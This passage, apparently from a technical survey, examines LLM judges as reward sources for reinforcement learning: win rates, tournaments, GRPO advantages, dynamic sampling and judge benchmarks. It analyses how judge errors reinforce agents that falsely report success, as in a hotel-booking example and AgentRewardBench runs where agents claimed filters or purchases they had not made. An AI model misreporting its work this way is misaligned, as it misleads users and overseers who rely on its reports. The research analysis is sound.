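A pairwise judge gives no score, but a program can compute one by counting wins. For a group of $G$ outputs to the same task, the win rate of output $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An output that beats five of seven others gets 0.71. Every comparison has one winner, so the average over the group is always 0.5, however good or bad the policy is. The training reward can't show progress, and Liu and colleagues had to track it by comparing the policy's outputs with GPT-4o's.

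In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used win rates because these guarantee some difference between outputs. They trained agents on open-ended work such as travel planning. As an agent improves, its runs become more alike and their pointwise scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When they scored the same runs repeatedly, the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between runs. Their judge therefore compares two runs, in both orders, and the one with the higher total score wins.

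A knock-out tournament can replace the full set of comparisons between runs. The judge first compares every run with a reference run, which the policy produced without random sampling. The results determine the seeding, so that the strongest runs don't eliminate each other early. *ArenaFlow* (2026) adopts this tournament and converts each run's final rank into a reward of $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of runs and the winner has rank 0. Five runs would get rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

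In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of converting a judge's verdicts into rewards, using the same 72-billion-parameter judge and the same policy, which learned to search the web and write research reports. After one pass through the training data, GRPO with a single pointwise score per report reached 38.6 on a research benchmark. Scoring each rubric criterion separately gave 42.8, win rates over all pairs gave 46.3, and the best tournament gave 52.3. Comparing reports probably helps here, but the size of the tournament's lead is doubtful. That tournament was the best of ten settings, whose results ranged from 41.2 to 52.3, and the setting that came last after the first pass came first after the second. The judge that supplied the rewards also scored the benchmark.

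Online DPO trains on the judge's choice between two outputs, so it needs no numerical score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) have the current policy write two stories for a prompt $x$, and the judge picks the better one. The update lowers the same DPO loss that Mahan and colleagues applied to judges, with the preferred and rejected stories in place of the right and wrong rationales. The policy then writes new pairs. Unlike in ordinary DPO, it keeps getting verdicts on its latest outputs, so it can adapt to the judge's mistakes.

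The judge compares each pair of stories in both orders. Each verdict counts as +1 for one story or −1 for the other, and the program adds the two. If the judge picks a different story when the order changes, the sum is zero and the program discards the pair as a tie. An invalid verdict counts as 0, so the program keeps a pair with one valid and one invalid verdict on the basis of the valid one. This filter catches verdicts that depended on position. It doesn't catch other biases, such as a preference for longer stories, that favour the same story in both orders. The scoring also treats a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one.

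### Keeping the best of several attempts

A judge can also choose which outputs a model should imitate. The program samples $k$ outputs, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to reproduce it:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \le k} s_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the selected output $y^*$ for the task $x$. The selected output gets all the weight, so training pushes the model away from the other outputs only because probabilities must sum to one.

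To prepare their web agent for reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues had a larger model attempt each task four times, used GPT-4.1 to judge the attempts, and kept the shortest one judged successful. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and the judge wrongly accepts one failure in ten. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the four is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. Choosing the shortest run may make the problem worse, because an agent that gives up early and claims success produces a short run.

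Developers can also repeatedly train the agent to imitate its own accepted runs. In the *OpenWebRL* experiments, the agent's success rate eventually fell below 30% with this method but rose above 50% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Only the GRPO run discarded uninformative groups, so the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

### One pass or fail for a whole run

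For long agent runs the usual signal is a single verdict at the end. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ in *OpenWebRL* is

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the run ended because of repeated format errors,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails the format check,} \\ J(\tau) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $J(\tau)$ is 1 if the judge accepts the run and 0 if it doesn't. Runs that never finish get $J(\tau) = 0$ without a call to the judge. For finished runs, the judge reads the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots and a text record of the actions and their effects. In the hotel example from the start, three screenshots from the end of a forty-step run would not include step 31, where the agent picked the non-refundable rate. The judge could only catch the mistake from the text record.

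GRPO converts the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of a group into advantages, the weights that decide how strongly each run becomes more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Now suppose the agent fails at the hotel booking in all four attempts. In three runs it reports that it couldn't find a refundable room. In the fourth it books the wrong rate and reports success, and the judge accepts the report. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The false success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each honest failure gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. (With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes the false report more likely and the honest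 ones less likely.

A correct judge would have given four zeros, and the task would have had no effect on the policy. All of the reward signal from this group comes from the judge's one mistake. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a KL penalty can still move the policy when all advantages are zero, but that movement is towards the reference model and unrelated to the task.

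The error has a larger effect when acceptance is rarer. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the advantage of an accepted run as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ runs in the group passed and $n^-$ failed. A lone pass among 16 runs gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in a group where half pass. GRPO's clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in response to one batch, but it does not change the advantage. A large advantage is useful when a rare success is real, because the agent has few chances to learn from one. Wang and colleagues are concerned that lucky guesses get the same advantage as sound solutions, and the same is true of runs the judge accepts by mistake.

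Graded scores don't remove the problem. If the judge gives four failed runs 2, 2, 2 and 3 out of 9, the advantages are again −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, even though all four scores are low. Expected scores of 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 would produce the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns small random differences between scores into full-sized updates, as Zhang and colleagues warn. *CoRPO* (2025) points out more generally that GRPO reinforces a failed run whenever it scores above its group's average, which happens often on difficult tasks.

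Some variants of GRPO leave out the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that four GRPO variants ended within four percentage points of each other after 80 steps of training on school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. The run was short and the task had checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about training with a noisy judge.

### Why false successes weigh most on hard tasks

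Groups with identical rewards are common. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), every attempt was wrong in 36% of the groups produced by a 0.6-billion-parameter model under ordinary GRPO, and in 25% of those produced by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Many developers use dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical rewards and draws further tasks until groups with mixed rewards fill the batch. This keeps the amount of useful data per update steady, and in *OpenWebRL* it made training more stable.

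Dynamic sampling uses the judge's verdicts to decide which groups are informative. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that if the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, all $G$ runs in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Of these all-failed groups, the program keeps only those in which the judge wrongly accepts some but not all runs, so with a perfect judge it discards them all.

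The table works this out for groups of four, assuming a judge that accepts every real success and, independently, one failure in ten.

| Agent's true success rate | Groups kept, perfect judge | Groups kept, imperfect judge | False successes among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 47% | 66% |
| 50% | 88% | 87% | 9% |

The judge is equally accurate on failed runs in every row. On the task the agent completes half the time, most accepted runs are real successes, so the judge's errors do limited damage. On the impossible task, the judge rewards a failed run in every group that remains after filtering.

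The filter also changes which tasks the agent trains on. According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a task type's share of the groups kept is proportional to its original share multiplied by the fraction of its groups with mixed rewards. If half of a training set is impossible tasks and the other half is tasks with a 50% success rate, a perfect judge would leave only groups from the second half. With the imperfect judge, 28% of the groups kept come from impossible tasks. Developers may not notice this change, because ordinary training logs need not record which groups the filter discarded. The logs in that project did not, and its developers could not reconstruct the mixture of tasks they had trained on.

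Discarding all-zero groups can add to the false signal, though it doesn't create it. Those groups would have contributed nothing, but some of the groups that replace them also contain a false success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that on hard tasks the filter hardly changes the average advantage of accepted outputs but greatly increases the average penalty on rejected ones. In the hotel example, the runs with honest reports would receive that penalty.

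Easy tasks have the opposite weakness. If all four runs succeed and the judge wrongly rejects one, that run gets −1.73. But the agent still has three real successes to learn from, so the error is less likely to teach it something false. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### Credit for single steps

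A group's advantages belong to whole runs, while the policy produces one step at a time. Multi-turn GRPO deals with this by giving every step the advantage of its run. Leaving out clipping and length adjustments, the update follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is what the agent wrote at step $t$ of run $i$, $h_{i,t}$ is the history it had at that point, and $T_i$ is the number of steps. The advantage $A_i$ has no index for the step. In the falsely accepted hotel run, the sensible search at step 3, the wrong click at step 31 and the misleading report at step 40 all get +1.73. If the judge had caught the error in a group with some real successes, the good search would have been penalised along with the click.

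Over many runs this partly evens out. Good searches occur in both successful and failed runs, so their positive and negative weights tend to cancel, while the wrong click should appear mostly in failures. This requires a lot of data and correct verdicts. If the judge regularly accepts runs that end in a confident report, the report becomes associated with high reward.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe two standard remedies. One credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't affect the past. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, every action still gets the same credit, so this changes nothing. The other gives each action its own advantage,

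$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward from the current situation and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a_t$ there. If the agent has a 60% chance of success before step 31 and 10% after the wrong click, the click gets −0.5 and the earlier search is unaffected. Estimating these values normally takes a second trained model, which GRPO was designed to avoid. A judge could assess every step instead, at the price of many more verdicts per run.

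Rubrics provide information about intermediate behaviour with fewer resources. For the hotel task, a rubric might award points for entering the right dates, looking for refundable rates, selecting one, and reporting the booking accurately. Four failed runs could then earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 instead of four zeros. Their advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the agent would learn from a task it has never completed. The rubric in *ArenaRL* covers the logic of the agent's reasoning, its choice of tool calls, and the final answer.

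However, the program usually adds the criteria up into one number and spreads it over the whole run as before, so the intermediate steps don't receive individual credit even though the judge looked at them. *ArenaFlow* tries to assign credit within the run, using the run's advantage as a starting point. A further problem, which Yang and colleagues raise for research reports, is that a policy may quickly satisfy simple or stylistic criteria while its use of evidence stays weak.

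### The cost of judging during training

Every finished run needs a verdict before the policy can learn from it, and a reasoning judge may write as much text as the policy does. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train policies and another 32 to host the judge, for about 120 hours per training run. Their highest-effort reasoning judge averaged 982 tokens per verdict, compared with 43 for the low-effort version. A non-reasoning judge writes only the score.

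Comparing outputs within a group takes even more computation. A group of $G$ outputs contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The table shows the number of judge calls per task.

| Method | 8 outputs | 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One score per output | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Seeded knock-out, both orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 28 | 60 |
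| Three unseeded knock-outs, one order (Yang and colleagues) | 21 | 45 |

Liu and colleagues found that with groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, so they kept those experiments small.

Judging agents also costs more per call because the judge has to read a long record with images. In *OpenWebRL*, a typical training run made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. To avoid this cost, the developers distilled their own small judge.

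Dynamic sampling adds to the compute needed for judging, because the program uses the verdicts to decide which groups to discard. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws twelve candidate tasks for every place in the batch and samples 16 outputs for each. It therefore checks 192 outputs for every 16 that enter the update. These checks take little compute, since a program runs the query and compares the result. A judge in that role would have to give a verdict on each of the 192.

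## Benchmark tests of small fine-tuned judges on text

The claim that a small judge can replace a large one dates from 2023, when four teams released the open judges PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The teams fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on verdicts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or people. Each team reported accuracy comparable with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but measured it on a test set that resembled its judge's training data.

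### The first judges outside their own test sets

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran each judge on the other teams' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. The first three columns show the percentage of cases where a judge agreed with the labels. The last shows the correlation between its scores and the labelled scores, where 1 is perfect.

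| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On its own test set, each judge came within seven points of GPT-4 or beat it. These results are partly circular, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests. Prometheus matched its test's labels better than GPT-4 did, presumably because a different version of GPT-4 generated them.

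The judges' performance fell most when the test format differed from their training format. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and when it had to choose between two, it agreed with only 24.6% of JudgeLM's labels. The 54.2% in the table comes from having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare answers, did badly on Prometheus's scoring task. Auto-J was trained on both formats and generalized best, even beating PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. On MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, while GPT-4 scored 67%.

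LLMBar provides the most worrying evidence about using such judges as rewards. Four of the benchmark's five sets pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that is more fluent or more detailed. On these sets, the fine-tuned judges chose the correct answer between 17% and 47% of the time and GPT-4 between 64% and 77%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A judge that scores 20% strongly and consistently prefers the polished wrong answer, so a policy trained against it would get more reward for polish than for correctness.

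The judges had also largely stopped following instructions. When prompted to reason before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in the format they had learned. When Huang and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%. Prompts that asked Auto-J and Prometheus specifically about factual errors or toxicity made little difference. But the paper overstates the contrast with proprietary models. Worked examples also lowered GPT-4's score on PandaLM's test by eleven points, and on a safety benchmark a tailored prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

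Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on a single task had turned the judges into narrow classifiers. To test this, they trained three models on the same judging data: a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote its verdict, the same model with an output layer that returned only a class, and DeBERTa, an older type of model about a twentieth of the size. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. They also agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4, so generating text added almost nothing. But the researchers didn't run the judges' base models on these tests, so some of the gap to GPT-4 may reflect the existing limits of small models in 2023 rather than the effects of fine-tuning.

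Their remedy was to keep the small judge for the cases it handles well and send the rest to GPT-4. They estimated the judge's confidence by measuring how widely it spread its probability over possible next words and subtracting the same measure for its base model. Sending the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the GPT-4 cost.

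### JudgeBench and objectively correct labels

A judge can agree with human or GPT-4 labels by judging style rather than correctness. To rule this out, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer, both from GPT-4o, and the correct and incorrect answers have almost the same average length.

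Each judge is given every pair in both orders. It passes a pair if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The table shows the scores and the share of pairs on which a fine-tuned judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

| Judge | Correct | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
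| Auto-J-13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork critic, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 40.9% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 52.3% | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 64.3% | – |
| o3-mini at high effort, prompted | 80.9% | – |

Random guessing scores only 25% when both orders of the answers count, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they treat 50% as the guessing score and describe most of the fine-tuned judges as far below it. JudgeLM-7B scored about the same as guessing, and Auto-J and Prometheus 2 did somewhat better. PandaLM scored below guessing, mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. PandaLM and JudgeLM can also read only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

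Fine-tuning seems to have helped. The Skywork critics, 2024 judges built on Llama 3.1, outscored their base models by 12.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 70 billion. Prometheus 2 also scored far above its base model, which chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts. These results qualify the diagnosis by Huang and colleagues, since a fine-tuned judge can be narrow and still be much better than its base model.

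Small scalar reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored higher still, at 59% to 64%. Tan and colleagues put the best of them level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the order of the answers can't affect a scalar model, so one that guessed at random would get 50%. Four of the five models scored exactly 50% on the code questions.

The harder obstacle for a small judge is that judging these pairs takes nearly the same ability as answering the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and three other large models also had overall judging scores within about seven points of their solving scores. Results varied widely by subject, with all four models scoring higher at solving than at judging on code, and the reverse on mathematics.

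Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 53.9%. A small judge that beats GPT-4o on the standard set is therefore beating it on questions selected because GPT-4o made mistakes on them.

### Reasoning judges from 2025 and 2026

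Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts, the method described in the section on training, produced much stronger small judges. In the table below, "one" means a judge had to be right in a single order, and "both" means it had to be right in both orders. All scores are percentages.

| Judge | Benchmark | Orders | Score | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J4R-7B | PPE, three subsets | both | 49.1 | GPT-4o 50.9, o1 72.9 |
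| J4R-7B | JudgeBench | both | 56.9 | GPT-4o 50.3, o1 83.7 |
| J4R-7B | ReasoningJudgeBench | both | 45.0 | GPT-4o 45.3, o1 73.1 |
| J1-8B | JudgeBench | both | 42.0 | o1-mini 64.2, DeepSeek-R1 68.9 |
| J1-70B | JudgeBench | both | 60.0 | o1-mini 64.2, DeepSeek-R1 68.9 |
| J1-70B | RewardBench | one | 93.3 | o1-mini 87.1, DeepSeek-R1 90.6 |
| RRM-7B | RewardBench | one | 82.2 | GPT-4o 86.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2 |
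| RRM-32B | RewardBench | one | 91.2 | GPT-4o 86.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | JudgeBench | probably both | 63.1 | DeepSeek-V3 59.7, Qwen3-235B 66.0 |
| Think-J-32B | RewardBench | one | 90.5 | GPT-4o 86.7, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.2 |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. DeepSeek-R1's JudgeBench score is 68.9% in one of these papers, 73.1% in another and 74.9% in a third, presumably because the prompts and settings differed. A gap of a few points between judges from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

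In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 10,000 pairs from two collections, one of competition mathematics and one of logical reading comprehension. They used a version of GRPO that compares rationales across both orders of a pair. The paper reports that the judge beats GPT-4o by 6.7%. This is a relative gain over an overall score of 47.2 for GPT-4o, but the three benchmark averages the paper lists for GPT-4o have a mean of 48.8. J4R's mean is 50.4, so its lead is about 1.6 points.

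J4R's overall lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from JudgeBench. On PPE and ReasoningJudgeBench the two models are close, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. The JudgeBench result is more impressive because that is the benchmark where J4R had no training questions from the same source. However, GPT-4o scored only 50.3% in this comparison, while Tan and colleagues measured 56.6% with a similar prompt that allowed ties. J4R's 56.9% is almost the same as that higher score. Overall, the specialised 7-billion-parameter judge matched GPT-4o on reasoning problems but remained far behind the proprietary reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

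Most of J4R's improvement came from changing its verdict less often when the order of the two answers changed. On JudgeBench, the judge that J4R started from picked the same answer in both orders on 68.9% of pairs, and that answer was right on 49.1% of all pairs. After training, the figures were 81.1% and 56.9%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the judge's accuracy when it was consistent, which was 71% before training and 70% afterwards. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the same calculation gives 55% and 56%. A training program that discards pairs with inconsistent verdicts, as the one by Raychev and colleagues does, would therefore keep more pairs with J4R, but about the same proportion of them would be judged wrongly.

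Specialising lowered J4R's accuracy on a benchmark of helpful and harmless chat answers from 83.3% to 77.8%. However, a small judge uses little enough computation to be run many times. By majority vote over 30 verdicts, J4R reached 64.9% on JudgeBench. A 32-billion-parameter judge that writes long rationales scored 54.3% with a single verdict, which took about the same computation as J4R's 30.

Size made a large difference to the performance of the J1 judges from Whitehouse and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter version came close to OpenAI's o1-mini on JudgeBench and beat it on the other five benchmarks in the comparison. The 8-billion-parameter version scored below o1-mini on all six, by 22 points on JudgeBench. J1's training pairs came from chat requests and competition mathematics, so its training domain includes the mathematics in PPE but not most of JudgeBench. RewardBench isn't an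 independent test of either version, because the developers used it to choose which model to keep.

J1 outperforms DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on a narrower range of tasks than the J1 paper suggests. The paper describes J1 as better on tasks without a checkable answer, based on RewardBench's chat and safety questions. But on the 10,200 pairs in PPE that people had voted on, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0%, GPT-4o 67.1%, J1-70B 66.3% and J1-8B 60.3%. J1-8B's smallest gain was in predicting people's preferences.

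RRM-7B, the smaller judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*, shows the same split. It scored below GPT-4o on RewardBench overall, with the largest gap on ordinary chat questions (87.7% to 96.1%). But when each model picked one of 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, RRM-7B was correct 82.0% of the time and GPT-4o 56.9%. RRM-7B's lead was much smaller on graduate-level science questions (49.2% to 46.3%). Unlike the 32-billion-parameter version, RRM-7B was not trained on a set of checkable mathematics questions, so its skill at mathematics most likely comes from its base model, which learned to reason from text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

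In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on many judging formats together with general instructions, because earlier judges were too narrow. CompassJudger-2-7B scored 74% on a test of instruction-following, slightly above its own base model, while two other judges built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 44% and 55%. So a judge can still do more than classify if its training data is broad enough. CompassJudger-2-7B averaged 72.1% over four judging benchmarks, level with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, open models many times its size. The comparison included no proprietary models.

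The judge's 63.1% on JudgeBench is the best result here for a judge of this size, but the benchmark is partly in domain. The training data includes answers to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 154 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs come from a harder test derived from MMLU. The percentages also fit a set of 620 pairs, which combines those built from GPT-4o's answers with those built from Claude's. If that set was used, the scores aren't comparable with the other JudgeBench scores above. Scoring probably took both orders of each pair into account, since the base model scored only 23%, which would be implausibly low for a single order.

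The most recent of these judges comes from *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 10,000 examples. These were mostly human preferences from a separate dataset, so the benchmarks are largely out of domain. Fine-tuning raised the model's RewardBench score from 86.5% to 90.5%, though it had nearly matched GPT-4o's 86.7% before fine-tuning. The improvement on RM-Bench was larger, from 68.3% to 79.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 68.8%.

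These comparisons support using a small judge in place of GPT-4o on problems with a definite answer, if the judge's base model reasons well. None of them includes a leading proprietary model from 2026. On JudgeBench, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges already scored lower than the proprietary reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025.

### What a benchmark score shows about a reward

A judge that can't tell right from wrong answers on a benchmark is unlikely to do so in training on similar tasks. A high score is much weaker evidence of how a judge will perform in training than a low score is, because the benchmark task is easier. The judge for the Indian-language model described earlier scored 88.3 on JudgeBench and still made its policy worse.

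To measure the connection, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten scalar reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They corrupted the training data for each by randomly reversing a different share of the labels. One reward model at a time then played the part of the truth, which gave 90 combinations of a reference model and an imperfect one. They optimised a policy against every reward model and computed

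$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average score from the reference model, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy optimised directly against the reference. If the starting policy scores 1.0, the imperfect reward raises it to 2.2 and the reference raises it to 3.0, the ratio is 0.6, so the policy achieved 60% of the possible improvement.

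Accuracy on RewardBench only partly predicted this ratio. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several answers, and 0.61 for PPO, which changes the policy's weights. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. In PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always ranked second. Scores on individual subjects could be almost useless as predictors. For example, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.15 with the result on mathematics after PPO.

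These figures are probably optimistic for real judges, whose errors tend to be more consistent than randomly reversed labels. The experiment also used only scalar reward models, so it doesn't directly measure how well a generative judge's benchmark score carries over.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training, a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, while a benchmark usually contains other models' outputs. This mismatch is one explanation for the weak link. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from the starting policy instead, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64.

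The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs for PPO compared one of the best answers with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to how far each method shifts the policy. PPO produces better answers as training proceeds, so the reward model has to distinguish among good answers, which a benchmark full of obvious mistakes doesn't test. Using more than two answers per question also improved the prediction.

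Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that training depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's outputs for the same prompt. A pass-or-fail judge that always separates excellent answers from terrible ones could do very well on a benchmark made of such pairs. But if a policy produces eight similar answers to a prompt, the same judge might pass them all, leaving GRPO no difference in scores to learn from.

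Frick and colleagues developed Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the source of several scores above, by comparing possible benchmark measures with results from language models trained on the rewards. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which introduced PPE, suggests that accuracy on individual pairs may be the better guide when a judge will supply rewards, and rank correlation when it will rank whole models. A judge that ranks models well could therefore still be a mediocre source of rewards.

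Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. They propose designing benchmarks around over-optimisation, so that a score reflects the signal a policy receives as well as agreement with people. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that the performance of optimised policies was weakly related to RewardBench scores but strongly related to scores on a new benchmark, RewardMATH. RewardMATH compares a correct solution with several wrong ones, which reduces the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in five when there are four wrong solutions. It also keeps the solutions similar in other respects, so a judge can't pass by recognising a difference in style.

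*RewardBench 2* reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-n results across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward model's performance depended on whether it and the policy came from the same model family, so a judge's leaderboard rank may not hold for a policy built on a different base model.

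## Benchmark tests of judges on recorded agent runs

To test a judge model, researchers record agents attempting a set of tasks. People label each run a success or a failure, and the researchers compare the judge's verdicts with these labels.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors are accepted failures or rejected successes. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Success recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and failure recall is the share of failed runs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a success recall of 100% and a failure recall of 0%.

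For a reward, accepting failures is usually the worse mistake, since GRPO then reinforces them, most strongly when real successes are rare.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, a judge with success recall $s$ and failure recall $f$ has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $s = 90\%$ and $f = 80\%$, precision is 82% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 33% for one that succeeds one time in ten. A judge with high precision on a balanced benchmark can therefore be wrong about most of the runs it marks as successful when the agent usually fails.

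### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) was the first benchmark to test judges on recorded runs by web agents. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs. On a sample of runs that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

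None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision. The most precise, a prompted GPT-4o, scored 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. In one of these, the user wanted a list filtered by an ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had applied the filter, and the judge repeated this claim and passed the run. Another user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the purchase was complete.

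The benchmarks' own checking programs had the opposite problem, recognising only 55.9% of the successes, though their precision was 83.8%. One program rejected a correct answer about the nearest national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the park's name. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. A GPT-5.5 judge and a benchmark's programs disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of them. Some of the tests below treat such programs' verdicts as the truth, so they probably count some of the judges' correct verdicts as errors.

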